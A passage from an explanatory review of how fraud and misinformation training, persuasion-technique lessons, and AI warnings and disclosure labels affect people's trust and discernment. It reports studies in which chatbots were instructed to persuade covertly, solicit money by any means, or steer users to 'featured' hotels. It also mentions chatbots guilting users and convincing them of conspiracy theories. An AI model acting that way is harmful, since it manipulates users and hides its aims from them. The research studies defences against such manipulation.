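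There is little evidence from trials with older adults, although many fraud campaigns target them. There are also few documented cases of trained people refusing real contact from a bank, hospital or emergency service, but such refusals may not be rare. A bank can count the customers who lose money to scammers, but when a customer doesn't answer a genuine call, it usually can't tell whether she was suspicious or just unavailable.

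A bank or clinic could run a useful trial by giving some customers a fraud lesson and then recording how many respond to its next genuine message. It would need to count customers who ring back as responding, because otherwise it would record the most careful customers as having refused.

### Calling back on a known number

The bank customer in the earlier example could ring back using the number on her card. Ringing back lets people act on their suspicion without refusing help, because they no longer have to judge how convincing the caller is. A scammer may know the customer's name, address and recent purchases, but he doesn't control the number on her card. A number he gives her, or one in a suspicious text, could lead back to him.

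Teaching people not to judge messages by appearance matters more now that AI can write convincing personalised scams. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written phishing emails aimed at particular people, recommends that training concentrate on verification and reporting, and stress that personal details don't prove a message is legitimate, but it didn't test such training. Its participants often became suspicious when an email made a request they would normally expect by phone, on Microsoft Teams or through an internal website. This is a sensible reason to check, but an honest colleague may sometimes use an unusual channel too.

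Lessons about what to do may also work better than lessons about what to look for. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that clicking on one fake email and seeing the training page made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Pages that encouraged employees to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect, while pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. But the study didn't randomly assign the pages or measure how people treated genuine emails.

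People rarely check unless someone encourages them to. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants chose to look for more information about only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones. They also can't check everything. The warier person in the earlier example, who believes 63% of true messages and 23% of false ones, would have to investigate nearly 390 of every 1,000 messages. It makes more sense to check only requests that involve money, passwords, health or anything hard to undo.

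The same habit can help with advice from AI, but the user has to check the advice itself, not just where it came from. A call to the bank confirms who sent a message, but a genuine chatbot can still give a wrong answer. If a chatbot tells a man that he can safely take two medicines together, he can ask a pharmacist first and take them only if the pharmacist agrees. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

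Checks on a chatbot's answer have to be independent too. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a bit like calling the number in a suspicious text. A second chatbot may be more useful, but it could repeat the error if it learned from similar data. The user can check a tax rule on the tax authority's website, and can test code somewhere it can't do any damage.

Some advice is harder to check. A man who asks a chatbot whether to leave his job can't ring anyone for the right answer, but he can check the salary figures it gave him.

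## Emotional appeals and persuasion techniques in honest messages

When people can't check a message, they often judge it by its wording. But honest people use many of the techniques that resistance training teaches as warning signs. For example, a doctor may mention her qualifications, or a newspaper may report that a minister has lied. Whether the training helps depends on how often a technique appears in honest messages, and on whether people learn to treat it as a clue or as proof of manipulation.

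### How much a technique reveals

A persuasion technique is evidence that a message is false only if it is more common in false messages than in true ones. Statisticians measure the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of false messages that use the technique divided by the share of true messages that use it. If the ratio is 1, spotting the technique doesn't help a reader judge whether the message is true.

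*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and found that about 65% used an emotional appeal. Fact-checkers had rated only 4% of the claims true, and the paper gives no separate figure for those, so calculating a likelihood ratio requires an assumption. If emotional appeals occur in 65% of false claims and 50% of true ones, the ratio is 65/50, or 1.3.

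A reader can use this ratio to update her suspicion. If 5% of the messages she sees are false, the odds that any one of them is false are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If the message is emotional, she multiplies those odds by 1.3 and gets 0.068. The emotional appeal should therefore raise her estimate that the message is false only slightly, from 5% to about 6.4%.

Rejecting every emotional message instead would do her a lot of harm, because out of 1,000 messages she would avoid about 33 false ones but lose 475 true ones.

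The next table shows how much depends on the share of honest messages that use a technique. It assumes that 65% of false messages use one and that 5% of all messages are false.

| Share of true messages that use the technique | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a message using it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 4.1% |
| 65% | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 6.4% |
| 20% | 3.25 | 15% |
| 5% | 13 | 41% |

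In the top row, the technique is slightly more common in true messages than in false ones. In the bottom row, it is 13 times as common in false messages as in true ones, but a message that uses it is still more likely to be true than false.

A lesson that covers only false messages can therefore mislead people even if everything in it is true. Someone who hears that 65% of false claims are emotional may misremember this as 65% of emotional claims being false, when the correct figure in this example is 6.4%.

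Rarer techniques may be better clues. Conspiracy theories appeared in 5.5% of the claims that Guo and colleagues studied. If they appear in only 0.5% of true claims, the likelihood ratio is 11, and finding one in a message should raise the probability that the message is false from 5% to about 37%. But only about 3 of the 50 false messages in every 1,000 would contain one.

The ratio also depends on where people get their messages. Emotional appeals appeared in 80% of the fact-checked claims in Arabic but only 49% of those in German. Some of that gap may exist because fact-checkers in different countries choose different claims to check. Even so, a rule that works for one audience may not work for another.

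### Do techniques mark out misinformation?

The philosopher Daniel Williams makes a broader objection in a Boston Review article about *Foolproof*, a book by the inoculation researcher Sander van der Linden. Williams argues that the wording of a claim does not make it true or false. For example, whether someone rigged an election depends on what happened to the votes, not on how angrily people describe it.

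Williams then goes through the techniques taught in the game *Bad News* and finds honest uses for most of them:

- **Discrediting:** Reliable news outlets often discredit extremists, and *Foolproof* itself tries to discredit people who spread misinformation.
- **Emotional language:** Few things stir emotions more than Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech.
- **Polarization:** Van der Linden defines this as moving people away from the political centre, which feminists and anti-racists have also done.
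- **Conspiracy theories:** Some accusations of conspiracy are reasonable, such as the claim that senior members of the Catholic church covered up child abuse.

Williams adds that the most effective misinformation may show no technique. A website that reports only crimes by immigrants can get every story right. Its readers would have to know about the crimes it left out to see that it was misleading them.

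Williams is right that no technique proves a claim false, but a technique can still be a useful clue. A bank customer is right to notice spelling mistakes in an email if her bank rarely makes any, even though mistakes don't make an email fraudulent. There is evidence that emotion is such a clue. In their Instagram study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) cite several papers that found more negative emotion in misinformation than in other content.

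The disagreement is therefore partly about how well emotional language distinguishes manipulation from honest messages, which depends on the honest messages researchers choose for comparison. Emotional language may be a fairly good clue to manipulation when they choose news agency reports, but a poor one when they choose charity letters or campaign speeches.

Inoculation researchers also reply that they teach people to recognise bad arguments, whether or not the conclusion is true. The 2022 paper that introduced the five YouTube videos, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, says it drew the techniques from research that consistently identifies them as "epistemologically dubious", or poor grounds for believing something.

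Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message can be emotional without being fallacious, but they argue that its author could have presented the same content without exploiting anyone's feelings. They also point out that official sources can be manipulative, citing US President Donald Trump and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. frightening people about unproven links between the painkiller Tylenol and autism. In their view, training alerts people to attempts to manipulate their feelings and leaves them to judge the facts.

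This position is coherent, because a reader can notice that a headline is manipulative and still believe it. But the lessons don't make it easy to separate the two judgements. The Instagram video used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", which is both frightening and false. A viewer who sees only examples like this could easily conclude that frightening headlines are false.

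The reply also gives readers little help with the messages they receive. A hurricane warning could perhaps be calmer, but someone who gets an alarming one still has to decide whether to leave home.

### When an emotional appeal is legitimate

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the appeal to emotion as a problem by definition, because it is a fallacy. They cite the philosopher Douglas Walton, but he argued in a 1992 book on emotion in argument that appeals to pity or fear can be reasonable, and that they go wrong when they are irrelevant or make up for missing evidence.

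Robert Noggle, another philosopher, gave an account of manipulation in 1996 that explains the difference. He argued that a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator thinks is wrong for the situation. Fear makes sense on an icy road, for example, but guilt doesn't make sense when nobody was at fault. A passenger who makes a driver afraid of real ice is therefore helping him, even if she shouts.

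These ideas suggest four questions to ask about an emotional appeal:

- Does the emotion fit the facts?
- Does the message state those facts?
- Is it open about what it wants?
- Does it leave people time to think and check?

A truthful charity appeal can pass all four. Suppose a charity sends a letter that describes a girl who is losing her sight, asks for money, and explains what an operation costs and how many the charity paid for last year. Readers feel pity because the girl really is losing her sight, and they can see what the charity wants and decide whether to give. The letter would become manipulative if the charity falsely claimed that the girl will go blind unless they donate tonight.

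Some charity appeals are harder to judge. Every sentence in the letter about the girl could be true, but if the charity spends most of its money on something other than eye operations, readers will still be wrong about what their money will do. Readers' pity for the girl is reasonable, though a critic might object that one child's story moves people more than the news that thousands are going blind, and if anything they feel too little for the thousands.

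Similarly, a genuine photograph in a vaccine warning could frighten parents more than the risk justifies. Suppose a disease puts one in five infected children in hospital. A poster that shows a child in a hospital bed and gives that figure helps parents judge how worried to be. Without the figure, some parents may think that almost every infected child ends up in hospital.

An anti-vaccine post might show a mother whose baby died a week after a vaccination. Her grief is real and the dates may be correct, but the post makes readers afraid of the vaccine without giving any evidence that it caused the death. An honest health poster might also use a child's suffering to frighten parents, and someone who has only learned to spot emotional language would treat the two alike.

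The same questions distinguish the bank's fraud alert from the scam call, because the scammer's deadline leaves the customer no time to check. They also apply to a chatbot that tries to make a user feel guilty for ending a conversation.

The questions are limited because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether fear fits the facts. A parent has to know, or find out, how dangerous the disease is. Williams is right to that extent, because knowing the techniques can't replace knowing the subject.

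### Readers already distrust emotional language

People are already suspicious of emotional language before any training. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, wrote emotional and calm versions of the same false claims and showed them to about 2,000 people in two experiments. In both experiments, people believed the emotional versions less.

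A third test was a reanalysis of answers from 509 untrained people who had rated both true and false headlines. Emotional wording lowered belief in both, but by 2.5 times as much for false headlines, so it improved discernment in a test where half the headlines were true.

Phillips and colleagues point out that suspicion of emotional wording could do more harm than good in ordinary life, because most of what people see is true. If 5% of headlines were false, emotional wording would in total reduce belief in true headlines seven to eight times as much as belief in false ones. A lesson on emotional manipulation would then add to a suspicion people already have.

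Given these results, liars also have a reason to write calmly, because someone who has learned to look for outrage and fear may be no better prepared for a false claim written like a dull official report.

Honest writers, including scientists, may reach more people but convince fewer of them when they use emotional language. Phillips and colleagues examined 58,358 Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social media platform X attach to each other's posts. As negative language rose from about 7% to 60% of a note, the estimated chance that a reader would rate it helpful fell from 63% to 49%. Emotional notes may also have been worse in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Among the posts that the notes corrected, however, the more emotional ones got more likes and reposts.

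### Spotting manipulation and judging truth

In many tests of inoculation videos, people are asked to identify a manipulation technique, often in made-up statements that are neither true nor false. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested both this skill and the ability to tell true from false. In five studies with 7,286 people, they used headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative.

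A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. Combining the video with an accuracy prompt did improve discernment, because people believed more of the true headlines, whereas blanket skepticism would have made them believe fewer.

Pennycook offers a possible explanation in the podcast episode *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*. People who share misinformation online often care about the truth but aren't thinking about whether the content is true, and a reminder can prompt them to consider it. Similarly, after a lesson on emotion, viewers may search a headline for signs of manipulation and, once they find some, forget to ask whether the story is true.

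The Instagram study measured only recognition of the technique. Van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 34. Later, they used a one-question poll with two possible answers to test whether users could identify the manipulation in an invented headline. Of the 403 people who answered after watching the video, 60% got it right, compared with 38% of 403 people in a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

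A gap of about 20 points is large for such a short video, and the advertisements cost only $8.25 per thousand showings. But the poll had no question about whether the headline was true. It also had the same weakness as the YouTube trial, because it included no honest headline.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers couldn't assign users at random, and they polled only those who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of the people it reached. According to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, fewer than 1% of users in either group answered the first poll. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation and answer a quiz on it may already be better at spotting it. The five-month result probably came from different people, so it doesn't show how long any one viewer remembered the lesson.

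Other researchers have compared manipulative and neutral versions of the same news story. In one such test, described in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), the main question was how manipulative each post seemed. Keeping the topic the same is a good way to isolate the technique. But since both versions carry the same message, a reader who believed the neutral one and rejected the emotional one would be no better informed.

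Recognising a technique may not change what people do. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025), people watched an inoculation video and then scrolled through a simulated feed of 80 or 120 posts. The video had almost no effect on how long they looked at emotional posts or how they engaged with them.

### Alarming messages about a real threat

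Climate change is a hard case for this kind of training because the threat is real but some messages exaggerate it. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed some of 521 British participants a video about emotional manipulation, followed by climate examples such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". Everyone then scrolled through a simulated feed and rated eight climate headlines from 1 (not manipulative at all) to 7 (very manipulative).

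| Headlines | Rating without training | Rating with training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard climate headlines | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| "Doom" headlines | 4.40 | 5.34 |

Training made people more critical of the extreme headlines but didn't change their view of the ordinary ones. This suggests that a lesson can teach people to notice exaggeration without making them suspicious of a whole subject. The climate examples may have helped by showing people how extreme headlines differ from ordinary ones.

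But O'Boyle and colleagues asked how manipulative the headlines were, not whether they were true. Trained people were also more likely to flag the doom headlines and less likely to share them. That is a good result if the headlines were misleading, but not if some were accurate reports of alarming research.

Politics affected the ratings too. Without training, right-leaning participants gave the standard headlines an average of 4.00, compared with 2.71 among left-leaning participants. That gap is larger than the training's effect on the doom headlines. People may be calling messages "manipulative" partly because they disagree with them.

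### Teaching that a technique is not proof

A simple remedy is to tell people that using a persuasion technique doesn't make a claim false. Guo and colleagues call this a decoupling instruction and tested it on people and AI models.

Their lesson was based on the fact-checked claims, which 236 organisations had published in 51 languages between 2019 and 2024. The AI model GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics for each claim. Two researchers merged the roughly 28,000 labels into 48 strategies and sorted most of these into 13 groups, including authority, emotional appeal and fear. Some groups often appeared together, such as conspiracy theories with fear and fabricated information. Because so few of the claims were true, these patterns describe fact-checked claims but can't show how false claims differ from honest ones.

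In July 2026, 749 American adults each received one of five briefings:

- **No briefing**
- **An accuracy prompt**, which told them to ask themselves whether each claim was accurate
- **The decoupling instruction**, which told them to treat techniques as "one signal among others, not as proof a claim is false"
- **A lesson on techniques**, which explained the 13 groups, how common they were and which ones tended to appear together, followed by practice on three claims with feedback
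- **The full briefing**, which combined the lesson and the decoupling instruction

Each person then rated how believable 7 true and 13 false claims were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table also shows results for an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made the same kind of judgement while role-playing as American adults. Its figures for false claims cover only those it marked as claims it had no factual basis for judging.

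| Briefing | People, true claims | People, false claims | Gemini, true claims | Gemini, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Decoupling instruction | 5.08 | 3.12 | 5.45 | 4.17 |
| Lesson on techniques | 5.09 | 2.94 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Full briefing | 5.08 | 2.80 | 5.40 | 3.44 |

Among people, the full briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, an increase that was barely significant and stopped being significant when the researchers put back three people they had excluded for using a leaked survey link.

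The briefing seemed to help more with unfamiliar topics. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on topics that people said they knew little about, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison in advance. It makes sense that people would rely more on style when they don't know the facts, but they rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced those ratings.

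Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so there was no sign that the lesson made people cynical. But the experiment couldn't rule out a small drop in belief in true claims. If 5% of claims were false and every point of belief counted equally, a drop of only 0.012 points would cancel out the benefit of the full briefing.

The choice of claims also made the test easier than real life. The true claims came from a set of 40 plain statements of fact, such as the date of the Paris Olympics opening ceremony or the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum. An AI model wrote the false claims, and the researchers gave it information about persuasion strategies to use in four-fifths of them. People who had studied persuasion techniques therefore had an advantage, and they saw few honest messages that might have confused them. In this experiment, the lesson didn't make people doubt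 plain facts, but the results don't show how they would treat a truthful charity appeal.

This may also explain why the decoupling instruction made no clear difference to people. People who got it with the lesson did slightly better than those who got the lesson alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The instruction warns against rejecting true claims that use persuasion techniques, and the test contained few such claims.

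After the lesson on techniques alone, Gemini was worse at telling true claims from false ones, with its AUC falling from 0.68 to 0.60. Its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false claims stayed at 4.38. With the decoupling instruction added, its AUC rose to 0.81.

Surprisingly, a lesson on persuasion made the model doubt plain facts, possibly because the list of 48 strategies includes "specificity", which means giving details to create an impression of accuracy. Many of the true claims contained exact figures, such as the percentage of the US population covered by the FBI's crime statistics. A model looking for persuasion techniques might have counted this precision against the claims.

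The second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, didn't have this problem. On claims it had no factual basis for judging, the lesson alone widened its gap between true and false claims from 0.28 to 1.30 points, and the full briefing widened it to 1.66. The same lesson can therefore improve one evaluator's judgement and damage another's. Both models are small and older, so newer ones may respond differently.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether their findings could help liars. They had an AI model write 2,000 false claims, some with guidance from the list of techniques, and asked simulated people to rate them. The best guidance raised believability from 2.68 to 2.94, and giving the simulated people the full briefing lowered it by more than the guidance had raised it. Because all 2,000 claims were false, this doesn't show that the briefing helped them tell true claims from false ones.

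## Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them

A source warning changes how much people trust a speaker before they hear any claims, whereas a lesson on persuasion techniques leaves them to judge each message as it arrives. The warning takes seconds to read and needs no skill, which is useful when a chatbot can produce arguments faster than anyone can check them.

But the warning applies to everything the speaker says. Suppose a man thinks he has a 40% chance of being due a tax refund, and a chatbot argues that the chance is 90%. If he moves two-fifths of the way towards the chatbot's estimate, he ends at 60%. If a warning halves that movement, he ends at 50%. The warning makes his estimate less accurate if he is due a refund and more accurate if he isn't.

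A warning could still improve his discernment if it made him examine the chatbot's reasons more closely, because he should then reject bad reasons more often than good ones. Psychologists studied how people respond to warnings about persuasion long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

### Forewarnings before AI

Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed* (2003) combined experiments in which researchers told people to expect a message that opposed their views, such as an argument for new university exams. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people by 0.38 standard deviations. In the seven studies that allowed the comparison, warned people still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than people who had heard nothing.

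Warnings seem to work by making people think. When researchers varied how much a topic mattered to people, a warning had a large effect on topics with immediate consequences for them (0.92) and almost none on other topics (0.01). It also had no significant effect when people had to do an unrelated task between the warning and the message. A chatbot user who reads a warning and then answers a phone call may get little protection from it.

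This thinking wasn't necessarily fair-minded. Wood and Quinn concluded that warned people mostly strengthened their own side of the argument and looked for faults in the other. If warnings had made people more discerning, they should have reduced the persuasiveness of weak arguments more than that of strong ones. The review found no significant difference, though with only 17 studies it could easily have missed one.

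Wood and Quinn also found that some warnings temporarily backfired. People who had heard the warning but not yet the message moved towards the speaker's position by 0.37, and the shift was larger when they expected an expert. This is probably because people who expect to be persuaded agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. The shift disappeared if researchers cancelled the message, and it didn't make people easier to persuade once they heard the message. Still, a warning that emphasizes how persuasive AI is could make some users agree with the AI before they hear its argument.

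### Warning people before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning about AI on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that a language model can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that it may have aims besides informing people, because someone can instruct it to persuade or manipulate them.

In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used facts with some of them and emotional appeals with others. In the second, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. Some people in the second study also learned which side the AI would take.

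Across both studies, the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. On a 100-point scale, they reduced the shift in people's views by about 2 points, only a quarter of the average shift of about 8 points among unwarned people. The two percentages differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic before averaging, and some topics moved people much more than others, so "about half" is a rough figure. Knowing which side the AI would take gave no detectable extra protection.

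The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely given the data. This suggests that reading one paragraph about AI's possible motives didn't turn people against AI in general.

The experiment can't show whether the warning improved people's judgement or just made them more doubtful in general. Every AI in it had instructions to persuade, so the warning was always correct, and nobody talked to a neutral, accurate adviser. Tests that use only false headlines have the same limitation.

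The topics add to the difficulty because, as Orchinik and Rand point out, their political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides and so no correct answer to score. A warned person who kept her view on the minimum wage may have resisted a misleading argument or ignored a good one.

### Less trust, but almost as much influence

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the text, and the researchers edited it as a propagandist might.

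Before reading the article, some people saw a passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and make things up. In both experiments, this passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information. It didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their views about economics.

In the second experiment, which used a longer passage, the article's influence fell by 0.25 standard deviations, but this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). A correction after the article told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and described the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced influence by 0.36 standard deviations, though the difference between the passage and the correction could easily be due to chance. The views of people who got both were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

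Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted the article didn't know enough economics to find its flaws. The warning gave them a reason to be careful but no way to tell which arguments were wrong. This fits with *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (2024), in which Ecker, Prike and colleagues had more success discrediting a source after people had read its claims. Their stories were about everyday events, such as a restaurant closing, which most readers could reason about.

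The first experiment also tested ChatGPT's own disclaimer, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and advises users to check important information. Neither the disclaimer nor a passage praising AI changed trust or influence.

These experiments show that trust in AI and influence by AI can change separately. Orchinik and Rand reduced influence without clearly reducing trust, while Spearing and colleagues reduced trust without clearly reducing influence. The experiments differed in many ways, including whether people talked to the AI or read an article. But if influence can fall without trust falling, stable trust in AI doesn't guarantee that warned people would still take honest advice. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test this, because they used only misleading AI content.

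### Labels that say "AI-generated"

Governments and social media companies have mostly chosen the simpler measure of labeling AI content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first of two experiments, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Eight of the 16 were the original headlines, and ChatGPT had written the others from the same articles.

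Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered people's belief in them and willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a human had written them. A label saying that a headline was false had an effect of 9.33 points, so readers didn't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". Without labels, they rated the AI-written versions as slightly more accurate than the human-written ones.

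The second experiment partly explains this doubt. People assumed that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When the researchers told them that AI had only improved the wording, or had written a first draft, the label no longer made people skeptical. A newspaper that uses AI to tidy its grammar could therefore lose some trust if it labels its articles honestly but doesn't explain the label.

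The evidence suggests that an AI label doesn't protect people from persuasion, so it may not be worth this drawback. Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, have since tested a label in live conversations. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before a new European Union rule began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI.

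In the study, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that spoke for a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. The table shows how far people moved towards the campaign's position on a 100-point scale.

| What people saw | Average shift |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
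| An AI label | 13.1 points |
| An AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made no meaningful difference. Of the people who saw it, 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

This may be why labels affect headlines more than conversations. Without a label, readers can't tell who wrote a headline, and the headline gives them little other information to judge it by. People can already tell when they're talking to a chatbot, and they can consider the reasons it gives regardless of who wrote them.

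A label can also matter more when it separates some items from others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that a profile was AI-written lowered trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

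Showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. Compared with people who didn't see the instructions, they argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages, so they hadn't simply given up on the conversation.

This kind of disclosure could support discernment in a way that a general warning that any AI might be trying to persuade its user can't, because it would appear only on chatbots instructed to persuade. If every such chatbot carried a disclosure, users could be careful with those chatbots and still rely on the others, even if they couldn't judge any of the arguments.

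Such warnings depend on operators telling the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since an operator could otherwise mislead users about its chatbot's purpose. A criminal running a scam chatbot would ignore the rule and might benefit from it, because users who had become used to disclosures might take a missing one as a sign of honesty. As with fact-check labels, items without a warning can gain credibility when others carry one, and according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, this happens even after researchers explain how the labelling works.

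Disclosure could also hurt honest campaigns. People who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on each scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry about the effect on governments and other institutions that want to use chatbots to inform people and build support. For example, if a health service had to disclose that its chatbot encourages vaccination, the chatbot could become less persuasive even if all its facts were correct.

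The experiment may exaggerate this downside, because the disclosed instructions told the chatbot to hide its aim. Hiding an aim is manipulation, so people had good reason to object. A health service that had always been open about its purpose would have no instruction like that to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim together, so they can't say which caused the reaction.

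### Teaching people how a chatbot learns

Only one of the experiments on AI persuasion, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), compared a worthy request with a malicious one. It tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, copy example answers, and choose between responses to earn a reward. They also learn how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals.

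Half of the experiment's 274 participants used LLMimic, and the others watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third helped with a hotel booking but favoured certain "featured" hotels. Nobody paid real money, but the researchers asked people to act as if they were.

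| Chatbot's aim | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Malicious request for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, after adjusting for people's backgrounds. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. The share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth. The overall result was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the effect was not significant in any of the three scenarios on its own.

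The charity lost about as much support as the malicious chatbot. If giving to the charity counts as a hit and paying the malicious chatbot as a false alarm, d′ was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after LLMimic, while c rose from −0.12 to 0.07, as general wariness would predict. The calculation is rough because different people met each chatbot and someone can sensibly decide not to give to a charity. But Fan and colleagues similarly conclude that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that affects honest persuasion too.

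They also see some hopeful signs. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had used LLMimic gave more to the charity than the others ($72 against $63) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 against $61). When people who paid nothing are included, the averages were about $50 against $47 for the charity and $11 against $20 for the malicious chatbot. This could mean that LLMimic helped people direct their money to the more deserving recipient. However, only 11 people in each group paid the malicious chatbot, and the payments were imaginary, so the amounts are only suggestive.

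The hotel results are harder to interpret. People who had used LLMimic rated the booking assistant as more truthful and socially responsible, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that they could still recognise ethical persuasion. But the "truthfulness" question asked whether people felt they had enough information to decide. An AI model also classified 23% of the assistant's sentences as slanting information and another 15% as hinting at scarcity, both more than twice the rates for the malicious chatbot. The higher ratings therefore don't clearly show better judgement.

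### What people could lose

The charity appeal is a mild example of the harm general wariness can do. Wariness could do more harm if it made people resist conversations that correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite this work as evidence that such effects can last for weeks. In a later experiment by Boissin and colleagues, the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human, so the benefit seems to come from what the AI says rather than from any special respect for machines.

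Costello and co-authors report in a 2026 paper, cited by Fan and colleagues, that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. If a warning makes people discount whatever an AI tells them, it will protect them from this persuasion but also prevent an AI from talking them out of conspiracy theories they already believe.

The link between distrusting AI and resisting its corrections is only a correlation, so a warning might not have the same effect. People who distrust AI may also distrust scientists and journalists, and might have resisted the correction from anyone. Even so, a warning might give people who are already hard to persuade another reason to reject corrections.

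The size of the loss depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose an honest AI moves people 10 points closer to the truth, a manipulative one moves them 10 points further away, and a warning halves both effects. If 5% of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, the warning prevents 250 points of harm in those 50 conversations but removes 4,750 points of benefit from the other 950. To justify the warning, a point of harm would have to matter at least 19 times as much as a point of benefit.

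That is more plausible for a chatbot that asks for money than for one that answers homework questions. Showing the warning only when a chatbot asks for a payment or password would therefore avoid much of the loss.

### The missing experiment

To test whether a warning improves discernment, researchers would need to randomly assign people to see it or not, then pair each person with either an honest or a manipulative AI, which gives four groups. Suppose people start out 50% sure of the right answer to a question. An honest AI raises this to 70%, and a manipulative one lowers it to 30%. The table shows what two kinds of warning might do.

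| | Confidence in the right answer after an honest AI | Confidence in the right answer after a manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 70% | 30% |
| **Warning that makes people discount any AI** | 60% | 40% |
| **Warning that improves discernment** | 70% | 40% |

The right-hand column is the same for both warnings, so experiments with only persuasive or misleading AIs can't distinguish between them. LLMimic came closest to filling in both columns, but its honest and malicious chatbots made different requests, so people may have judged the request rather than the chatbot's honesty.

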